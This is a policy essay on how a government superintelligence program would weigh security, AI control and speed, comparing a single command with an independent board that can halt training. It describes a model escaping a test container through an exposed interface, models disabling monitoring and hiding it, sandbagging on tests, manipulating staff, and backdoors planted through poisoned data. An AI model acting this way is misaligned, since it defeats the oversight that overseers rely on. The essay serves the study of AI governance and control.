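# Balancing security, control and speed in a government AI program

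## What a government AI program would have to weigh

A government AI program is an effort, run or directed by a government, to develop the most capable AI systems. Its leaders would have to decide how much speed to give up to keep the work secret and the systems under control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recommends in its closing pages that such a program have "a dedicated function to balance security, AI control and containment, and capabilities progress". Under this recommendation, classified intelligence should inform the function and "competent operators" should run it, meaning people with the skill and authority to lead the program and a clear view of everything relevant to the choice. The recommendation is only two sentences long and does not explain how the function would decide when its goals conflict.

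The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and former special forces operators, some of whom toured a working data center with them. Many are unnamed in the report. The brothers also removed passages and randomized the length of the gaps so that readers can't guess the missing words. They told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that a complete version had circulated in the Trump White House. Perrigo described the report as hawkish in tone but neutral on whether to launch a program.

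Outsiders can check little of this. War on the Rocks (2025) credited the authors with "extraordinary inside access", but that access doesn't guarantee that their claims are accurate. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security holes that together would have let someone reach and remove the company's most valuable model. OpenAI replied, through Perrigo, that the claims "appear outdated". Many of the interviewees have also spent their careers attacking or defending secure sites, and people with that background tend to judge sites insecure. However, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the main point. It concludes that the data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

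### Leaks, loss of control, containment and lead

Leak risk is the chance that model weights, algorithms or plans reach a rival through theft, spying, insiders or careless disclosure. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so anyone who copies them has the system. Carelessness can be ordinary. The Washington Times (2024) reported that during an earlier investigation, Gladstone learned of people running AI experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Leaks can also happen in conversation. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single algorithmic insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

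Loss-of-control risk is the chance that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it, in ways they cannot correct. For example, a system asked to finish a batch of experiments quickly might switch off monitoring software that slows it down and conceal the change. Control means measures that keep a system within its instructions even if its own aims differ.

Nobody knows how large this risk is for superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. Harris and Harris report typical estimates of 10 to 80 percent, drawn from conversations with 12 unnamed current or former researchers at leading labs. Such a wide range from so few unnamed people doesn't help set a schedule, but it is some evidence that people close to the work take the danger seriously.

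Containment is the part of control that limits what a system can reach, such as networks, outside computers and its own weights. A simple example is running a model on machines with no internet connection. The Harrises doubt that containment would hold a true superintelligence with its own goals for long. They want containment for the period before such a system exists, when it could stop a model from copying its weights out of the secure environment and give early warning if the model tried.

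The program's lead is the time a rival would need to match its present capability. If a Chinese lab would need nine months to match the program's best model, the program has a nine-month lead. It could stop for six months to test and repair its system and still be ahead, if the estimate was right and the lab did not speed up.

### How each affects the others

Suppose a rival steals the weights in the second month of that six-month pause. It catches up at once, and the program loses the time it was counting on to finish its control work. Harris and Harris note that the rival may even pull ahead, because it adds the stolen discoveries to its own and still has its budget to spend. They would therefore secure the work before speeding it up, arguing that the United States has no lead until its labs are secure.

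That last claim is too strong. The authors assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret the American labs hold, yet they describe the Chinese company DeepSeek as near the frontier but not at it. Something besides secrets must be holding DeepSeek back, and they cite its chief executive, who said it was a shortage of advanced chips. They also concede that more computing power can produce better results from the same model. So theft can eliminate a lead in knowledge and model weights, but not a lead in hardware.

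Sabotage can lead to theft. One former operator told the Harrises that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data center, and the site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. A program that lost its best-defended site this way would have to stop work or move it somewhere easier to steal from.

A system that breaks containment can also leak its weights without anyone stealing them. The report's main example is from 2024 and involves o1-preview, an OpenAI model that later systems have overtaken. Testers asked it to recover a piece of text from a software container, a sealed-off environment on a larger machine, but a bug kept the container from starting. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new container that printed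 the text. The episode did no damage, but a similarly persistent system that could reach its own weights might put a copy outside the secure environment, where a rival could find it and run it without the program's containment.

An adversary can do harm without stealing anything. A former operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, warned the Harrises about rivals with access to the pipelines that supply training data. A rival who altered that data could plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that changes the model's behavior when a chosen signal appears. The finished system might pass its ordinary tests and still be open to the rival's control. Staff who saw it misbehave would have trouble telling whether the cause was a control problem or sabotage. The Harrises conclude that "control problems and security problems aren't separable", and their argument is strong on this point.

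Protecting against all of this would take time and shrink the pool of staff. The vetting that Harris and Harris describe includes checks on family locations and travel histories, continuous monitoring of communications, and the surrender of personal phones and laptops for review. They admit that such measures "slow down research and frustrate researchers". A senior researcher at one leading American lab estimated that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born, and many of those people might fail the checks or refuse them. Some of them work on control, and turning away a gifted control researcher lowers the risk of leaks but raises the risk of losing control of an AI.

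One proposal favors new sites far from cities, where eavesdropping is harder, but some researchers will not move there. An AI security expert said that defenses against most routine operations by the leading cyber powers would take at least one and a half to two years to install. Stopping those powers' top-priority operations would almost certainly require new buildings. IAPS likewise finds it simpler and cheaper to build security in from the start, which means paying for it before anyone is sure the program will need it.

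Rules for handling secret work long predate AI. A clearance is a government's formal judgment, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, though, a clearance holder sees a particular document only if the job requires it. Compartmentalization divides the work on the same principle, so that each person knows only what their own task needs. An engineer who makes training faster might never learn how the finished model behaved in its safety tests. A spy in that job could then steal only part of the program, but very few honest staff would see all of it either. Harris and Harris heard from several security professionals that the present Top Secret process is too slow and leaves out useful evidence, much of it public. They suggest faster, private background checks and wider use of an existing scheme that lets US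 national laboratories hire foreign talent.

Vetting, construction and testing take time that rivals can use to advance. Harris and Harris write that falling behind China is "just as bad" whether the cause is theft or excessive security. That may be true once the program has fallen behind, but until then it can still relax a burdensome rule, whereas it can never recall stolen weights. They also warn that if the program came very close to superintelligence before it had the tools to control it, pushing forward "could create more problems than it solves".

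### The decisions it would face

Somebody has to settle these conflicts case by case. That balancing body might be an office, a board or a single official. Its work would arrive as particular requests, most of them urgent:

- Whether to start a training run. The hard cases are runs that forecasters expect to produce a model useful as a weapon, since the same run may produce one that is harder to control.
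- Whether to use a finished model inside the program. Internal use speeds up research, and lab insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025. It also exposes the program to any fault in the model before outsiders have examined it.
- Whether to widen a model's access to networks, tools or outside computers. The Harrises give the example of loosening containment so that a system can support offensive cyber operations.
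- Whether to admit a researcher whose talent is plain and whose background is not.
- Whether to share a finding with another team, a company, an ally or the public. A better way of catching deceptive models might help a rival keep its own systems under control, which the program could well want. Publishing it might also reveal how capable the program's models have become.
- Whether to halt. The Harrises want the power to stop development after evidence of a serious breach, after evidence that control will be too difficult, or when oversight itself is at risk of failing.

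Deciding whether to halt after a breach is difficult. If a rival already has the weights, halting protects whatever the program discovers next, but it also gives the rival time to use what it took. The decision depends on what was stolen and how quickly the rival can use it, and the program would have to rely on its own investigators and on spies to find out.

### How the idea reached Washington

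Talk of a government takeover began inside the industry. During a lab tour for Gladstone's earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing the most advanced AI research. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he predicted that the government would get involved as superintelligence approached. According to Harris and Harris, the essay brought the idea into mainstream national security debate.

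Five months later, the idea had official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", which would be aimed at "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition describes superintelligence. They proposed broad multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, noted that the commission had unanimously passed the annual report containing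 the proposal, and MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the AGI program was the top recommendation of 32. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, also urged "moonshot" programs on the Manhattan Project model in SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*.

As of early December 2026, no such program is publicly known to exist. The nearest thing in the United States is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its announced work includes consulting AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, and consumer and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*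 that the task force has no statutory authority. In June, Trump also floated partial public ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026), but owning shares in a company is very different from directing its research.

A government could still keep a program secret by quietly directing work inside data centers that companies already run, which would be much harder to spot than a dedicated site. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a dedicated American site would use too much electricity to hide from foreign intelligence services.

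## The case for one command with a balancing function inside it

A government that started such a program could put speed, security and control under one chain of command and make someone in that chain responsible for weighing them. Supporters expect the warning signs of a dangerous system to be too ambiguous for rules written in advance to settle the hard cases. They also expect a race with China that leaves little time for each decision. Under those conditions, they argue, only people who see every relevant factor can decide well. Harris and Harris call the trade-offs between speed and security "extremely context dependent" and want people with full access to strategic assessments to make them.

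Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes conceals what it has done. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the program should stop and investigate. If the rival stole the previous model last week and is already building on it, the program could lose its lead during a long investigation, and the rival might finish a system with the same fault. A tester who knows only about the concealment can't tell which situation the program is in, and neither can an intelligence officer who knows only about the theft.

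### The argument against leaving it to companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument at length in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), mainly as a forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected something looser than outright nationalization, perhaps a joint venture in which the leading labs "voluntarily" merged and worked with the Defense Department much as Boeing does. But he also thinks a government project is the only sane option.

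One of Aschenbrenner's reasons is that superintelligence would be a weapon, and if a company built it, the chief executive would control it. He thinks that person could plausibly overthrow the US government. He has little faith in the labs' own governance structures, which he says collapsed at their first test. He is presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. By contrast, he credits the government's courts, its constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders with restraining a very powerful military for a very long time.

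Those restraints may not carry over to AI. Aschenbrenner himself writes in a footnote that a lab chief planning a coup wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a president or general who ran a government program. Officers can refuse an illegal order only if they are needed to carry it out. Harris and Harris, who trust existing institutions much less than Aschenbrenner does, write that American checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and they are right to want new ones.

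Another reason is espionage. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese intelligence. Doing so would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and government protection of the data centers, and he thinks this alone makes a government project necessary. His argument shows that the government would have to help guard the work, but not that it would have to direct it. Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency to work with every leading lab on security now, whether or not a national program ever starts.

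Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is stronger. A lab with a three-month lead could use those months to fix a fault, but its competitors would catch up while it did. He thinks labs would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and he doubts that they would. Edouard Harris made a similar point on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Securing Superintelligence*. He said that if Sam Altman shut OpenAI down because the technology was too dangerous, the other labs would carry on. The host, Nathan Labenz, was more hopeful that one leader's sacrifice might persuade the others to follow, and Harris conceded that it was possible, especially if the leader published alarming test results. A merged program would have no domestic competitors, so it could pause whenever its lead over foreign rivals allowed.

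Aschenbrenner doesn't think regulation could serve the same purpose, because he expects the crucial period to be more like fighting a war than setting standards. In his example, the safety measurements on the latest system look ambiguous and nobody quite understands why. The leaders are considering a three-month delay to the next training run when they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. They would be unlikely to find guidance for that decision in a standard written two years earlier.

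Aschenbrenner admits that a government project might handle this badly, and the history he cites is discouraging. After Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, officials set up a committee that took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. In 1941, the committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted the letter, believed that official sluggishness delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the program's key officials, but otherwise leaves the design of a "sane chain of command" to others and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it.

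### The pieces of Gladstone's design

The Harrises took up that work after reading *Situational Awareness*. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that it wasn't clear a program would be the right decision, but someone should think it through in case one happened. Their report's recommendations about control, command and funding include most of the mechanisms for a balancing function.

Several leaders, each representing a different side of the program, would have to approve a major training run. Harris and Harris name strategy, security and control as the sides, and they want the process to be "balanced and fast". Joint approval is meant to stop any leader from quietly accepting a risk that another leader is responsible for. For example, a head of strategy who wants a new cyber weapon by spring would have to persuade the leader responsible for keeping it under control.

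The program would also have an ombudsman of AI control, an idea that Harris and Harris credit to a former senior intelligence executive. The ombudsman would consider the risks whenever the program wanted to make its systems more capable or loosen their containment. This role would be closer to an in-house risk officer than to a typical ombudsman, who investigates complaints and stands somewhat apart from management. The brothers want at least one full-time person with deep technical expertise in the role, reporting directly to the program's leadership and having "some amount of authority" over development and deployment across the program.

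They insist on the direct line because they expect real signs of trouble to be ambiguous and easy to dismiss. Suppose a model lies in some tests, and engineers train it until the lying stops. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognize the tests. A manager with a deadline will want to believe the first explanation. Many of the lab insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their own leaders would act on signs of deception under that pressure.

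Overseers would talk to the technical staff "directly and constantly" instead of relying on managers' reports. Dozens of people in the labs and government complained to the brothers that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. So the design adds protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. A control researcher who thinks the official assessment is too optimistic could tell the program's leaders without risking their job.

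Overseers who can question everyone would be hard to combine with compartmentalization, because they will learn nearly everything, which makes them excellent targets for a spy. Harris and Harris acknowledge that the program would have to closely restrict the information behind major decisions. Their design therefore needs a large staff in which only a small group knows almost everything.

Those few people would also need protection from the AI. Harris and Harris propose experiments in which testers use the program's own models to try to convince certain staff of something false but strategically important. Once a model proved persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to query it alone. This precaution is sensible for a body that relies mainly on judgment, but it protects staff only against direct conversation. A leader who never speaks to the model may still rely on summaries it helped write.

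Harris and Harris want a power to halt the program if there is a serious breach, systems become unmanageable or oversight is failing. That power would have to exist well before anyone needed it, and it would depend heavily on intelligence about China. Leaders who knew little about Chinese progress would find it very hard to stop, because they would have to assume the worst. Harris and Harris argue that better spying could give the United States the option, which it lacks today, of not building superintelligence at all if it seems unlikely that anyone could control it.

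Harris and Harris also want the program to actively delay China's work from the beginning. This is perhaps the best reason for putting everything under one command. A regulator who needs three more months for testing can only ask the developers to wait, but a command with authority over covert operations could try to slow the rival by three months instead. The option is dangerous. They admit that it risks escalation, and add that planting a backdoor in a rival's model could itself cause a loss of control.

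Finally, control researchers would get their own budget of staff and computing power. Harris and Harris say that most current control work protects companies' brands, such as by keeping models from saying anything controversial, and won't scale to superintelligence. They think the government would have to pay for much of the other control work because companies have little commercial reason to. They cite OpenAI, where departures by senior technical staff suggested that the company hadn't given its control researchers the computing power it had promised.

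### Who would own it, and who would pay

After talking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, Harris and Harris concluded that if a single department oversaw the program, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. The department has limited experience with the supercomputers used to train modern AI, but it has expertise in supercomputers generally, and in infrastructure, security, energy and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It can also sustain larger projects than DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The department could sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centers to oversee the program.

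However, most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside the government, didn't think the government could run the work well from day to day. The specialists said AI changes too quickly and requires large, confident bets on people and money. So Harris and Harris would limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. The labs would build the systems in a public-private partnership.

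That compromise makes it less clear who is in command. Company managers would set the daily pace of the work, while the department would watch for problems that might require slowing down. The balancing function would have to connect the two, but the recommendations on ownership don't place it in the department, in the partnership or above both.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, the policy group that called for "moonshot" programs, proposes a more military structure in its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. A general would lead a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, under the White House's "AI czar". The model is Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production in 2020. A general could decide quickly, but the memo gives nobody the job of weighing loss-of-control risk against speed. It also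 recommends several parallel programs, which might race one another unless the White House coordinated them.

The White House has so far turned to the intelligence director and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rather than the Energy Department or a general. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), the two jointly lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has until about the start of February 2027 to report on the federal government's responsibility for AI.

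The largest cloud companies were expecting to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. Harris and Harris put that at almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending and think a secure program would cost significantly more. They therefore propose that private investors pay for making the systems more capable. Once the program knew it could sell a model securely, those investors would share the profits. The government would pay for security, control and oversight.

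The split makes financial sense, but it brings commercial pressure back into a program that is meant to avoid it. Someone would have to declare each model safe to sell, and the investors would earn nothing until that person did.

Harris and Harris recommend no-year money for the government's share, meaning money that remains available until the agency spends it. Congress usually gives agencies money that expires at the end of the fiscal year, and when it fails to agree on a budget it often passes a stopgap that holds spending at the old level. With no-year money, a budget dispute wouldn't interrupt control research halfway through a training run. Harris and Harris note that Congress dislikes the arrangement because it means giving up some power. That loss matters more here than they suggest, since the yearly budget would be one of the few regular occasions when elected outsiders could make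 the people running a secret program explain it.

Some people want the government to take over AI for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a handful of "oligarchs" should not hold a weapon of mass destruction while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls this a "sovereignty question" and says the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Fifth Amendment would be an obstacle to taking the companies without payment, because it requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

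Ackerman wants power over AI to pass from its owners to the public, while Aschenbrenner and the Harrises mostly want to win a race safely. These aims conflict in places. The Harrises would pay investors to keep them in the program and tie the labs closely to the intelligence agencies. Ackerman objects to paying the owners and counts the industry's ties to what he calls the "Security State" among its dangers. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) make a milder case for public ownership in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defending government stakes in major companies for their "civic dividends". None of these arguments settles how fast a publicly owned program should go.

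### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Harris and Harris don't know of anyone who has designed oversight for a program like this, so they look to the nuclear chain of command, which also has to combine security, quick responses and democratic accountability. The specialists they consulted told them that the president doesn't always have to give the launch order. In some contexts, base commanders or similar officers have delegated authority to launch, subject to further checks, because waiting for the president would take too long.

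The only published source Harris and Harris give for this is *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans during the Cold War. That is thin support for a claim about present practice, but the lesson they draw from it is reasonable even if the claim is out of date. Some decisions in an AI program would have to be made too quickly or too quietly to go up the chain of command. A cyber operator may have seconds to respond to a defender mid-operation, for example. The program could define such choices narrowly and delegate them in advance, while a decision such as starting a major training run would need approval from several people and someone answerable to voters. Harris and Harris let the program's designers decide which decisions to delegate and how many people must approve a major one.

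The comparison is weaker for checking the order itself. A launch order has very little content. Harris and Harris write that the people operating nuclear weapons choose roughly where to aim and whether to launch. An officer can compare the order's code with one in a safe, and if they match, the officer knows that the order is genuine and what it requires.

A prompt, the written instruction a user gives an AI system, can ask for almost anything. The program could use codes and keys to prove that an authorized person sent it, but this wouldn't establish that the request was proper. A long series of harmless requests might add up to a forbidden one. Even when a request is proper, the system chooses how to fulfill it. The o1-preview testers gave a legitimate instruction, and checking the sender or the wording would not have shown them how the model would carry it out. Harris and Harris recognize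 that the program would need a way to validate prompts, but they don't specify one.

A more basic difference is that an AI system may be dangerous during training or internal testing, before anyone has decided to use it. A warhead in storage doesn't do anything, so nuclear safeguards can concentrate on the order to use it. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI because of this difference. Even the people who make pathogens have trouble controlling them, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories. If an AI program followed this comparison, it would put its strictest checks on making and testing new systems, well before any decision to use them.

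### One training run, step by step

Suppose the program's forecasters expect the next training run to produce a model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. The program badly wants that model, to protect its own data centers and disrupt Chinese ones. But the control tests on the current model are ambiguous. In 6 of 200 trials, the current model left an important step out of its account of what it had done. The control team is evenly split over whether it was hiding something or writes poor summaries.

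The ombudsman would assess the run because it would make the program's systems more capable. The ombudsman could question both halves of the team without their managers present, and might learn that the researchers who blame poor summaries are also the ones with a deadline. More trials would take six weeks, but the head of strategy has a classified estimate that a Chinese lab is only four months behind. The head of security believes the new model would help protect the data center and is willing to sign. The head of strategy signs too, but the head of control refuses.

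The published recommendations don't cover what happens next. If all the leaders must agree, the refusal stops the run, and any leader can stop any run. If a majority is enough, the run goes ahead despite the objection of the one leader whose job covers that danger. If the head of the program makes the final decision, the signatures are only advice. Any of these rules is consistent with what Harris and Harris wrote, but the rules give the head of control very different amounts of power.

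A capable leader might look for a compromise before it came to that. Harris and Harris want the program to favor the narrowest tools that would preserve its lead until it is confident it can control broader systems, so it might train a smaller model for defending networks and leave the rest for later. It could also run the new model only on isolated machines, with two people present for every query. The best thing about a single command is that one person can find such compromises by changing the model's design, the site's security and the schedule together. But a model trained to defend networks has to learn how attackers get in, and the o1-preview episode took place during a test of these skills.

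If no compromise is available, the decision will probably depend on whether the head of control has to show that the model is dangerous or the program has to show that it is safe. Six suspicious trials out of 200 don't prove either, so the run would start under the first rule and wait under the second. Harris and Harris would allow a halt when technical data indicates that controlling superintelligence will be too difficult. Read literally, this puts the burden of proof on the doubters, so it would favor carrying on in an ambiguous case.

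A numerical standard would be no easier to set. Lab researchers' typical estimates of the chance of losing control of superintelligence start at 10 percent. If the program's leaders believed even that figure, a limit of one in a thousand would forbid the last step. Yet Harris and Harris say they are optimistic that researchers can solve control "well enough for the purpose". Either they expect the estimates to fall a long way or they would accept a risk that no regulator of aircraft or power stations would consider, and they don't say which.

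Jeremie Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his brother had deliberately avoided questions of bureaucratic design and that their thoughts on the subject were "not set in stone". That is a fair defense for leaving open which department should own the program, but a weaker one for leaving open the tie-breaking rule, because without one nobody knows whether a refusal to sign stops anything.

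The ombudsman's authority is just as unclear. "Some amount of authority" might mean a right to be heard, a right to delay a run until leaders respond in writing, or a veto. Without a veto, the final decision stays with leaders who are also responsible for winning the race, which is why some people would rather give an independent board the power to stop work. A veto would make the ombudsman a second commander on every question of control, and supporters wanted a single command partly to avoid having two.

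## The case for an independent board that can stop the program

Supporters of an independent board would accept a second authority over the program. They worry that leaders whose job is to stay ahead of China will read ambiguous test results as good news, especially when China is close behind. They want the board, rather than the people responsible for the program's speed, to decide when to slow it down, and they want the board's refusals to be binding.

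Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) developed such a design in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* after interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, and considers only how to make a centralized program less dangerous. Her seven features are rules for reporting danger, procedures for pausing, a board with binding authority, internal audit and risk monitoring, a division that tracks rivals and plans for crises, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on using AI to speed up the program's own research. The board is central because most of the other features either give it information or need its approval.

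### Reports, checkpoints and votes

Technical teams would report on a regular schedule, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective compute grew by a set factor or a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. Effective compute is the computing power behind a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't choose the factor, but she notes that OpenAI's rules called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew sixteenfold, a team would report four times under OpenAI's rule, twice under Anthropic's and once under Google DeepMind's.

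The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, so the program's leaders would have some warning. Urgent reports would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to rush critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

The board would vote at checkpoints in training and use that a system could not pass without its approval. It would vote before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and before post-training, when developers refine the model's skills and behavior. It would vote again before anyone in the program used the model, and whenever staff wanted to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

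At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The board would decide how much risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the rule for new civilian reactors, whose designers must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

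A supermajority of the board would have to vote to proceed. She doesn't give the number of members or the size of the supermajority, but on a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes. Any two members could then stop a training run.

In the earlier example of 6 suspicious trials out of 200, this rule would require the technical team to show that the next run was safe. The team would probably fail while half the control team disagreed, so the run would wait. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the rule to be this strict because a model may recognize tests and underperform on purpose, and because leaders who fear a rival will be tempted to gamble when the results are inconclusive.

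The board would also approve a limit on how much AI could speed up the program's research. If AI made development 30 times faster, reviewers might need at least 30 times as many hours to keep up.

### Stopping a run in an emergency

Checkpoints don't help with a danger that appears halfway through training. For that, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, trigger an immediate halt. For example, a technician who saw a model trying to reach machines outside its training environment would call a designated contact, who would stop the run. Senior staff would take turns as the contact, and the one on duty would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

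Longer halts would need more senior approval. Within an hour, the technician might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Unless someone resolved the problem at a lower level, the board would decide whether to resume, which would require a safety case and usually a supermajority. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same contact, because the data center would have no outside connection for a remote shutdown.

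Other industries already work this way. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and many construction sites let workers refuse a job they think is dangerous. A worker on a production line can usually see the fault, but a technician in a compartmentalized program who notices something odd may not know enough about the rest of the system to recognize it as dangerous.

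A spy could abuse the rule by repeatedly reporting false dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that the need for senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage. She also offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a halt and the compliance or risk monitoring team would quickly review the request. Whether that would be quick enough depends on how suddenly the program could lose control of a system. Some people think an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this idea speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, so she considers letting any staff member order an immediate halt the most cautious policy.

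Her reply works for short halts. Ten false alarms would delay the program by perhaps ten hours and draw attention to whoever raised them, and a spy could do far more harm by copying the weights. But someone who tampered with test results might convince the compliance team and then the board, and hold up the program for weeks. Senior approval wouldn't catch the tampering if everyone relied on the same results, so other people would need to repeat the tests before a long pause.

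### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Before each vote, a risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of each bad outcome, such as loss of control, if the model went on to the next stage. The team would have no part in the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 National Research Council report about risk assessment in the federal government, which dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. Assessing a risk means describing it as accurately as possible, while managing it involves value judgments about which risks are worth taking. If the same people do both, the decision they want may distort their estimate. For example, if the limit is 1 percent, a manager who wants to proceed has a strong reason to find fault with an estimate of 3 percent and very little reason to question one of 0.5 percent.

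However, the 1983 report called only for a clear conceptual distinction between the two tasks, not for separate staff, because separation might keep people from talking to each other. That is a serious concern in AI, where the people who know a model best are often the ones who trained it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes and the pressure of a race justify a separate team anyway, and suggests weekly meetings to keep the teams sharing information. She admits that there is no well-established method for making the estimates.

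For the same reason, she would separate the intelligence analysts who track China from the teams building AI, so that nobody could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify moving faster. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious.

### Hearing from dissenters

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel for researchers who think the official assessment is wrong but don't see an emergency. Some agencies have channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement, but hers would have to resolve it. Her main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process.

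The NRC (2023) describes the process in a management directive. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position normally talks to supervisors first, then files a written statement that explains the disagreement and what might happen if the agency doesn't act. A panel of experts, usually three, reviews the case. The employee can suggest panel members, and one of the people suggested usually joins. The chair can't be the employee's immediate or second-line supervisor. An employee can also file through a surrogate, a manager who presents the case without revealing who wrote it. After the panel reports, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal.

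The NRC's dissent process is a poor model for an independent board in one important respect, because the panel's report doesn't bind the manager, who normally heads the office where the disputed document originated. The NRC also lets contractors file a dissent but not appeal the decision, and in a public-private partnership many of the technical staff would be contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse would open the AI program's dissent channel to contractors and suggests internal auditors as panel members, but she doesn't say who should make the final decision.

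Dissents often concern what is lost by waiting. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one generator, and the owner asked to extend that to 21 days and then to 62. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed, and some of its own staff filed formal dissents, according to Lochbaum's critical account of the case, *NRC's Decision Making* (2017).

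Speed would be a problem too. The NRC's goal was to resolve a dissent in 135 business days, or about six months, by which time an AI program might have trained another model. In March 2026, the agency cut the goal to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a dissent now work on nothing else, and a new tool ranks each case by its importance for safety. The shorter deadline would suit an AI program, but the ranking might not, because experts often disagree about whether an odd result matters for safety. The most important dissents could easily get a low rank.

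### What the board could do, and who would sit on it

Civilians would lead the board, and its members would be technical experts who could judge a safety case. Congress would give the board the legal power to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of finished models for listed kinds of research. Members would have the same access to data centers, staff and information as on-site contractors. A simple majority could make decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new testing method.

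Hastings-Woodhouse considers three earlier bodies as models. One is the Interim Committee, which officials set up within the Manhattan Project in 1945 to advise the president on nuclear energy, including the use of the bomb against Japan. It shows that civilians can oversee a secret military program, but the four physicists who advised it had little power. They were not full members, and nobody had to follow their recommendations. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with them about using the bomb. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the experts would be full members with binding votes.

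She prefers the membership rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five nuclear safety experts, no more than three of them from the same party, and the Senate confirms them.

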